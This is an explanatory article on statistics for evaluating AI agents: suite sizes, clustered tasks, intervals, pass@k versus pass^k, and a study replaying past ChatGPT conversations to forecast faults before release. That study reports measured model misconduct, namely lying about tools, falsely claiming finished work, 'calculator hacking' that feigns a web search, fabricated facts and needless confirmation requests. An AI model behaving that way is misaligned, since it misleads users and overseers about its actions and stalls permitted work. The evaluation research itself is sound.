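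Two runs of the same model can also disagree, and Liu and Han typically found 13% disagreement on hard tasks. Running each task several times reduces this part of d and can be cheaper than writing more tasks.

### When 20 to 50 tasks are enough

These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's advice that new teams start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes can have large effects, which take fewer tasks to detect. Suppose a new prompt raises the shop's pass rate from 40% to 70%, and the two versions get different results on 40% of tasks. The formula gives 27 tasks. The exact version of McNemar's test, which is safer at this size, requires about 40.

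With 50 tasks and 20% disagreement, the smallest difference the shop has an 80% chance of detecting is about 16 points. A mature agent rarely improves that much at once. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within what a user has authorised, reports similar limits for its 45 paired scenarios. The smallest difference it can detect is 18.5 points if the two conditions disagree on 10 scenarios, and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45. Anthropic says that mature agents may need larger and harder suites to detect smaller effects.

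A significant result from a small suite can also exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose the candidate is truly 5 points better and the models disagree on 10 of 50 tasks. Only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant, so a significant lead for the candidate has to be at least 16 points. The shop would usually miss the improvement, and when it did detect one, its estimate would be more than three times the true size.

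The same limits apply to parts of a large suite. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items but only about 26 per language. At its stricter 1% significance level, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points to be told apart in one language, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language. Similarly, the shop's 50 disputed refunds are better suited to finding faults than to choosing between similar models.

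Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally good. A team that wants to switch to a cheaper model needs to show that it isn't much worse, which can take just as many tasks as detecting a difference. By Singh's formula, if two models are truly equal and disagree on 12% of tasks, the team needs 1,855 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points or more. Singh gives this figure for showing that the difference is within 2 points in either direction, but 1,855 tasks give only about a 60% chance of showing that.

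### When tasks come from the same source

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If 10 of the shop's tasks come from one business customer with an unusual contract, a model that misreads the contract may fail all 10. Those tasks form a cluster, and they tell the shop less than 10 tasks from different customers would. With m tasks in each cluster, the effective number of tasks is

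effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation between results from the same cluster, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose 200 tasks come from 20 customers, with 10 tasks each and ρ = 0.3. They give as much information as about 54 independent tasks, since 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54.

Miller measured the effect of clustering in MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large. Six rewordings of one complaint also form a cluster, so Kaplan treats six paraphrases as one unit in the statistics.

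Clustering makes scores less precise, but the size of the effect varies a lot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. Clustering by code repository had a much smaller effect. Forty SWE-bench Verified tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

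Results from a suite with few sources aren't enough to estimate its clustering reliably. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling the two repositories, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 53% of the time. Using the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark instead raised this to about 94%, and three earlier systems were usually enough. The shop could likewise estimate the correlation from its previous comparisons, but it should start by drawing tasks from as many customers as it can.

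Not every group of similar tasks is a cluster in this sense. If the shop fixes the share of cancellations and disputed refunds in its suite, the mix can't vary by chance and adds no error. Qiu found that fixing the mix removed the extra variation in a set of maths problems grouped by subject and difficulty. On a 12,032-question benchmark, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to resolve. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raised the count to six. The higher count is right if those subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but not if the benchmark is only meant to cover those 14.

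In a comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' results, not between one model's passes. If both models do equally badly on a strange contract, it has little effect on the gap between them. Miller gives a version of the standard error that uses these differences.

### Intervals for small suites

If a model passes all 20 tasks in a small suite, p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the standard error. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. If the model passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. These errors come from the normal approximation, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve and that the observed score gives a good estimate of their spread. Both assumptions are unreliable when the suite is small or the score is near 0% or 100%.

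Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the bell-curve approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, on simulated evaluations with known pass rates. Even with 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the error was larger with fewer tasks. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

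For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every true pass rate that the observed score is reasonably compatible with, and calculates the standard error from each possible rate instead of from the score. For x = 1.96²/n, it is

(p + x/2 ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + x/(4n))) / (1 + x)

For 19 passes out of 20, this gives 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%.

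The Bayesian alternative treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s passes and f failures, the pass rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval is also about 84% to 100%. Both methods take a few lines of code with standard software.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired interval for the difference between two models on the same tasks was also too narrow on small suites. They recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, and they provide code for it. Their simulations let true pass rates fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the size of the error will differ for a suite whose models all score around 80%. At 100 tasks, the error is modest compared with what clustering can cause, but the better methods take almost no extra effort, so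 there is little reason to keep using the standard interval.

### Errors that more tasks don't reduce

Adding tasks doesn't reduce errors that affect every task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much scores depend on choices such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, rating the safety of replies and labelling political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what a team would have reported.

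In the safety ratings, 44% of the variance came from differences between judges. Suppose the shop's score would typically shift by 3 points if it picked another suitable judge. With 200 tasks and a score of 80%, the combined standard error is √(2.8² + 3²) = 4.1 points. With 1,000 tasks it is 3.3, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 3. More data can also make an interval less reliable. When Messing used one judge and one prompt to score 2,000 pairs of chatbot replies, the nominal 95% interval contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's scores.

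Judges matter less when the answers are clear-cut. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, most of the variance came from the questions, and prompt wording contributed under 3%.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published intervals reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The shop doesn't need to allow for harness differences, because it will use the model in one harness. But it can't ignore judge error, because the score is supposed to reflect what its experts would think, so it still needs their labels for both models' attempts.

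### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures matter even if they are rare, such as refunding the wrong customer. Suppose the agent does this in a share r of requests. The chance that n randomly chosen tasks contain no such failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

r ≈ 3 / n

If the agent never refunds the wrong customer in 300 tasks, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent could still refund the wrong customer up to 100 times a month. One failure in the 300 tasks raises the limit to about 1.6%. With 50 tasks and no failures, rates of up to 6% remain possible. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks without a failure.

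The bound assumes the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 tasks with no detected failures exclude only failure rates above 1.25%. The tasks also have to be a random sample of the requests the shop wants to draw a conclusion about, so 300 easy questions about delivery times can't be used to bound the failure rate on refund requests.

Concentrating on risky requests is usually more efficient than enlarging the whole suite. Disputed refunds make up 5% of the shop's traffic. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen disputed refunds without sending money to the wrong customer, the shop can rule out a failure rate above 1% for those requests. A 1% rate would mean 5 failures a month among 500 disputed refunds. The shop would need a separate check for errors in other kinds of request.

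Showing that a candidate fails less often takes many more tasks when failures are rare. Suppose the incumbent fails 1% of tasks and the candidate 0.5%, and they never fail on the same one. The models then disagree on 1.5% of tasks, and the sample-size formula gives about 4,700 tasks.

### Choosing a size

The shop can start from the number of extra successful requests that would justify the work of switching. If that number is 300 in 10,000, it is looking for a 3-point improvement on the suite, assuming the suite represents its traffic. At the 40 hours per task that Cognition spends, writing 1,740 tasks would take one person about 35 years. A team with thousands of simple cases, as GitHub had for secret scanning, might reach that number in weeks. Teams with tasks that take long to write often have to accept a suite that detects only larger differences.

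The table below gives the approximate number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the 5% significance level, with one attempt per task. The figures are for two models and independent tasks, so a team that compares several candidates or draws many tasks from the same customers needs more. Where the table gives fewer than 100 tasks, an exact test needs up to a quarter more.

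| Extra successes per 10,000 requests | True difference | Models disagree on 10% of tasks | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 points | impossible | 31 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 71 | 150 | 230 |
| 500 | 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 300 | 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 200 | 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 100 | 1 point | 7,840 | 15,700 | 23,500 |

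## How many attempts per task, and which pass rate should be reported?

A model can score differently each time it runs the same suite. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

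In one problem, a model had to change how the web framework Django loops over pages of results. Two attempts were identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second looked through the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

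A team that runs each task once can't tell a task the model always passes from one it passes half the time. Running several attempts shows the difference, but the team then has to choose how to summarise the results.

### Three pass rates

Besides pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) and pass^k (all k attempts succeed), teams report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose the shop's agent makes n attempts at the kettle refund and c of them succeed. The estimate of pass@1 is c/n. The other two estimates come from counting the groups of k attempts that the team could pick from the n:

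pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 7 of 10 attempts succeed, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts. One of those groups contains only failures, and C(7, 3) = 35 contain only successes. So pass@1 is 70%, pass@3 is 1 − 1/120 = 99.2%, and pass^3 is 35/120 = 29.2%. For a whole suite, the team calculates the figure for each task and then averages across tasks.

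*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) traces the pass@k formula to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and both pass^k and its formula to the 2024 paper on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench.

Both formulas are unbiased, meaning their estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions. Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives a simpler formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, but its estimates tend to be too high. If an agent passes a task half the time, its true pass^3 is 12.5%, but the simpler formula applied to ten attempts gives about 16% on average. But the unbiased formula gives zero whenever fewer than k attempts succeed, so it can't separate models on hard tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used the simpler formula for that reason in *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

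### Matching the pass rate to the product

If each customer gets one answer, pass@1 estimates the share of customers the agent serves correctly. This is the figure most teams need when they decide whether to switch models.

pass@k is useful if the product makes several attempts and something reliable picks the good one. A coding tool can write three patches and deliver one that passes the project's tests. A shop can't issue three refunds and keep the best. Without a way to pick, a high pass@k may mean very little. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a die that "passes" by rolling a six has a pass@10 of 83%.

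Even when a tool uses a fairly good check to choose among its attempts, its success rate falls short of pass@k. Suppose each patch has a 70% chance of being right, and the tests accept 90% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. Then pass@3 is 97%, but a tool that delivers the first of three patches that the tests accept gives the user a right one only 89% of the time.

pass^k suits products that must serve every customer correctly, and Anthropic recommends it for customer-facing agents. If three people a week ask for refunds on faulty kettles, pass^3 is the chance that the agent gets all three right.

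Pass^k doesn't measure how many customers the agent fails, though. Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 90%. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks, and the other fails every task one time in ten. Both fail the same number of customers on average, but pass^3 is 90% for the first agent and 73% for the second. The first agent may be easier to manage, because if the shop can recognise the requests that agent always fails, it can send them to a person. It therefore makes sense to report both pass@1 and pass^k.

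A team should choose which pass rate to report before it sees the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), warns against switching between pass@1 and pass@k to make a result look better. According to the guide, this training usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k, because the model tries fewer unlikely approaches.

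Milletarì and Kundu examined Qwen3.8-27B before and after such training. Its pass@1 on a set of business tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. A team that looked only at pass@20 would have missed about nine more successful requests in every hundred.

### How a larger k can reverse a ranking

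Suppose one agent always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt. The first agent leads on pass@1, 60% to 50%, but the second leads on pass@2, 75% to 60%. The second agent's pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%, while the first agent scores 60% on both.

Li and colleagues found similar reversals among real models. Their benchmark has 507 tasks in areas such as online retail, travel and insurance, and code checks whether each attempt leaves the right records in the database. Every model made 20 attempts at every task. These are the six models with the highest pass@1, leaving out those that the researchers trained themselves:

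| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 449 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

Kimi-K3 has the lowest pass@1 of the six models but solved the most tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 is only a point higher, yet it passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Astra got the same result on every attempt for 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3, so retrying would rarely have helped Astra.

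A language model played the customer in these tests, and its wording varied between attempts, so the last column also reflects how well each agent handles different phrasings. The shop won't test this if it repeats one fixed message 20 times.

### Why the average pass rate isn't enough

In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of passing three attempts in a row. This calculation is right for a single task with a 75% pass rate but usually wrong for a suite that averages 75%.

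Suppose the agent always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time. Its average is 75%, but

pass^3 = 0.5 × 1³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 56%

The tasks a model always passes stay at 100% however many attempts it makes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success rates vary across tasks, raising their average to the power k underestimates pass^k. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − average)^k, overestimates it.

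The errors can be very large. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the coding model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%. The shortcuts would predict a pass^5 of 10% and a pass@5 of 99%, but the measured figures were 49.1% and 76.2%.

Anthropic also says that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. This too describes a single task of medium difficulty. Across a suite, the figures can level off long before reaching those values, because the model always passes some tasks and never passes others. After 20 attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 had passed 79% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once and 48% every time. That gap is still wide, and Princeton's *Key Findings*, a page that tracks agent reliability, reports a substantial gap for every model it covers.

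### Attempts that aren't independent

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that each attempt starts afresh, which requires more than resetting the environment. Under the rules in *ThunderSync* (2026), the agent's history also restarts, and no attempt receives the solution or the grader's feedback from an earlier one. If a task never becomes available, testers must report the evaluation as incomplete instead of dropping the task.

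Retrying within the same conversation breaks these rules, because the agent can still see its failed work. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) examines the coding agent Verdent, which had a pass@1 of 76.1% and a pass@3 of 81.2% when it made consecutive attempts at the same problem. If the attempts had been independent and every problem had the same 76.1% success rate, pass@3 would have been 98.6%. The paper attributes the 17.4-point shortfall to errors from earlier attempts that remain in the agent's context.

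That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Differences in difficulty between problems also lower pass@k, even with fresh attempts. In the paper's data, the agent USEagent started afresh each time and reached a pass@5 of 49.5%, while the same calculation would predict 87%. To separate the two causes, a team could run the same tasks with fresh retries and with retries in the same conversation. If customers can ask the live agent to try again, the shop should test both anyway and report retries within a conversation separately.

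A cruder mistake is to count unit tests, which are small checks that each examine one part of a program, as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of setting n to the number of tests and c to the number that pass. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although both programs are broken.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as current practice, but they measured its effect on simulated agents, so their results don't show how often the mistake occurs in real benchmarks. In a small trial, a real agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests on five SWE-bench Verified problems but solved only one of the five.

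### How uncertain pass^k is

pass^k usually needs more data than pass@1. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 positions from Chinese chess, with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 22.1% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. The researchers then recalculated the figures using only ten randomly chosen positions at a time. In about half of these small sets, Gemini's pass^3 was zero.

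Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for how much the estimate varies on one task. If p is the true pass rate,

variance of pass^k = Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

where the sum runs from r = 1 to k. The part in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. For a task with a true pass rate of 70% and ten attempts, the standard error is 22 points for pass^3, compared with 14 for pass@1. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the formula for pass@k, and the standard error of pass@3 is only 5 points, because almost any group of three contains a success.

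Averaging over many tasks shrinks these errors, but agent benchmarks are often small. *Bank-World* (2026) tests banking agents on 25 tasks with eight attempts each. In one set of results, the best of four models passed all eight attempts on 8 tasks (a pass^8 of 32%), and the next best on 6 (24%). The Wilson interval for the best model runs from 17% to 52%, so its two-task lead is weak evidence that it is more reliable than the next best.

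A perfect record on repeated attempts at a task can be misleading, just as it can on a small suite. An agent that fails the kettle refund a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten attempts, which would give an estimated pass^3 of 100% with a standard error of zero.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often ranks models misleadingly when attempts are few, and they propose Bayesian estimates instead. If the shop starts by assuming that every pass rate is equally likely, ten successes in ten attempts give an expected pass^3 of 79%. That may be too pessimistic for an agent that passes most tasks every time. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues address this problem for pass@k in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* by using the results on all tasks to improve the estimate for each one.

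### Dividing a budget between tasks and attempts

For pass@1, the variance of a suite's score has two parts:

variance = (B + W/K) / N

N is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. B measures how much the true pass rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. Both add error to the measured pass rate. Extra tasks reduce the error from both, while extra attempts reduce only the error from W.

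Suppose B is 0.10 and W is 0.15, which is possible for a model that passes half its attempts:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running 500 tasks once each gives a much more precise score than running 100 tasks five times each. Even unlimited attempts at the 100 tasks would leave a standard error of 3.2 points. A team that already has 500 good tasks should therefore run them all once before repeating any.

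If tasks are expensive to write, repeating them can be the better use of money. Where a task costs t to write and an attempt costs a to run, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of attempts per task:

K = √((W / B) × (t / a))

If a task costs $200 to write and $2 to attempt, the best K is about 12 attempts per task. With a budget of $20,000, the shop could write 89 tasks and run each 12 times, for a standard error of 3.6 points. Writing 99 tasks and running each once would give a standard error of 5.0 points. The exact K matters little, since 95 tasks with five attempts each would give 3.7 points. If the shop expects to use the tasks in ten evaluations, the writing cost per evaluation falls to $20 and the best K to about 4. For cheap cases like GitHub's secret-scanning alerts, the best K may be close to 1.

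The shop can estimate W and B from any earlier run with K attempts per task, where K is at least 2. For each task, it calculates p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), where p is the task's observed pass rate, and averages the results over all tasks to get W. It then subtracts W/K from the variance of the observed pass rates to get B.

A team can calculate the standard error of its score from the tasks' pass rates alone, by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks. Counting each attempt as a separate task can make the standard error much too small. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points with the correct method and 2.5 points when they counted the 400 attempts as 400 tasks.

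Advice about how many runs to do can ignore the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team typically needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. Their calculation covers only the variation between runs on the benchmark's 500 problems.

### Comparing two models when tasks are scarce

Repeated attempts help more in comparing two models than in measuring one. Pairing the models' results on each task cancels much of the variation between tasks, but not the variation between attempts. That variation is independent for each model, so the two variances add up in the difference between their scores.

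Wang found in December 2025 that, in paired comparisons, the noise from attempts usually exceeds the noise from the choice of tasks. On the maths benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half the standard error from attempts.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that pass about half the problems have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant, assuming one attempt per problem and no pairing. Either pairing the results or averaging many attempts per problem lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

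Suppose the shop has 100 tasks and can't write more. For the difference between the incumbent and the candidate, B might be 0.04 and W 0.30, since W now includes the variation of both models. The standard error is 5.8 points with one attempt per task, 3.2 with five, and 2.3 with 20. Five attempts therefore cut the error by almost half, compared with just over a quarter when the shop measures one model. More attempts can't bring the standard error below 2 points. Running 500 tasks once each would give 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 for running 100 tasks five times each.

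The gain from averaging more attempts per task depends on how similar the models are. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point were so similar that the noise from tasks was only a sixth of the noise from attempts. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total error to about a quarter of its single-attempt level. Models from different companies probably differ more in which tasks they do well, so more of the noise can be reduced only by adding tasks.

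The balance also depends on sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 shifted the main source of noise from tasks to attempts. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the balance may differ for replies that a judge grades on tone or clarity. The shop can check its own balance by running both models three times on its existing tasks and calculating W/K and B for the difference between them. If W/K is still much larger than B, more attempts will help, but if B is larger, the shop will gain more from writing new tasks.

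## Can replaying past conversations predict how a new model will behave after release?

Replay tests a candidate model on the production log without turning each entry into a full task. The team takes a past conversation, deletes one of the model's replies and everything after it, and has the candidate answer the same customer message. If the shop does this with 1,000 recent conversations, it can count how often the candidate promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow. That rate forecasts how often customers will be promised such refunds if the shop switches models.

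OpenAI replayed past conversations to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did in real traffic (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
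2. The candidate writes the next reply, in a setup as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any new kinds to the list, freezes a grader prompt for each one and measures how often each fault appears. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed any important fault, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

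Because the sample is random, the share of replies with a fault can serve as a forecast without reweighting. Freezing the graders stops the team from adjusting them later to make the forecasts look better, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a judge misses half of all lies both before and after release, a forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

### The test on four releases

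The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast the effects of three model changes, the first two in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of fault before they looked at the real rates. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involve misconduct by the model, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. GPT-5 graded all the replies.

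The forecasts were compared with two baselines. The first was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. The second was a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
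|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Predicting rises and falls

In the nine content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, replay predicted 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts predicted 16. Across all the tracked categories, including misconduct, replay predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

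Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods differed on five of them, and replay was right each time. Under the paired test the shop uses for its models, two equally good methods would split five disagreements that unevenly about 6% of the time. Three of the five concern extremism, where every model had a 0.0% failure rate on the hard prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted those ties as wrong predictions.

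The other two disagreements better show why hard prompts can mislead. GPT-5.1 failed more of the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 (4.1% against 1.8%), but its live rate was lower (19.7 against 35.2 per 100,000). GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, less strongly. Like a suite built from the shop's past failures, these prompts include few of the ordinary requests that largely determine a live rate.

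### The forecast that nothing changes

Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts the common faults high and the rare ones low will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates, and both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

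Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance. If the forecast rate is p and the graders find K faults in N real replies, the forecast's score in that category is

score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. Replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two times in three. The study therefore does not support the claim that replay beats assuming no change.

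Three categories had the most effect on that average. Compared with the other method, replay did much better on lying about tools, worse by about as much on fabricated facts, and also worse on calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost even.

OpenAI points out that replay did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11 categories, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. A better argument for replay is that it can reveal a change before release, which a no-change forecast can't. For example, replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as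 often as GPT-5.2.

The results also moved as the team revised its work. These are the p-values at each stage:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from an improved replay setup. The final corrections fixed a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made replay look more accurate than it was. The only forecasts that Williams and colleagues made entirely before release didn't clearly beat either rival method. Outsiders can see this because the team registered each version and published all three results.

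### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate was only about three times the no-change forecast.

Such an error has two possible sources. The replay setup may differ from the live product, or users may have started asking for different things. To separate them, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

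live rate / forecast = (live rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / forecast)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of the setup, since both of its rates come from the same model and the same requests. The second measures the effect of the change in requests. Suppose the shop forecast 20 faults per 1,000 replies, found 25 when it replayed the new model on that model's own conversations, and saw 50 in live use. The total error would be a factor of 2.5, which is a factor of 2 from the setup multiplied by 1.25 from the changed requests.

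In OpenAI's data, the largest errors came mainly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This fits the earlier evidence that small differences in a harness can change a score. It is also fairly good news, because a team can repair its own setup but can't control what users ask.

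Changes in requests still matter. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March. Fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during that time. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations produced rates of harmful content within a median factor of 1.2 of the live rates. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce banned sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, 40% more often than GPT-5.5. But it couldn't fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much. A company that wants to check its forecasts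 has to keep a working copy of the setup that produced them.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the results the tools would probably have returned.

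They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 replaying work that GPT-5.4 had done. The simulating model could consult four things:

- the original session, so that the same command got the same result, including failures such as a lost connection
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
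- read-only versions of network services

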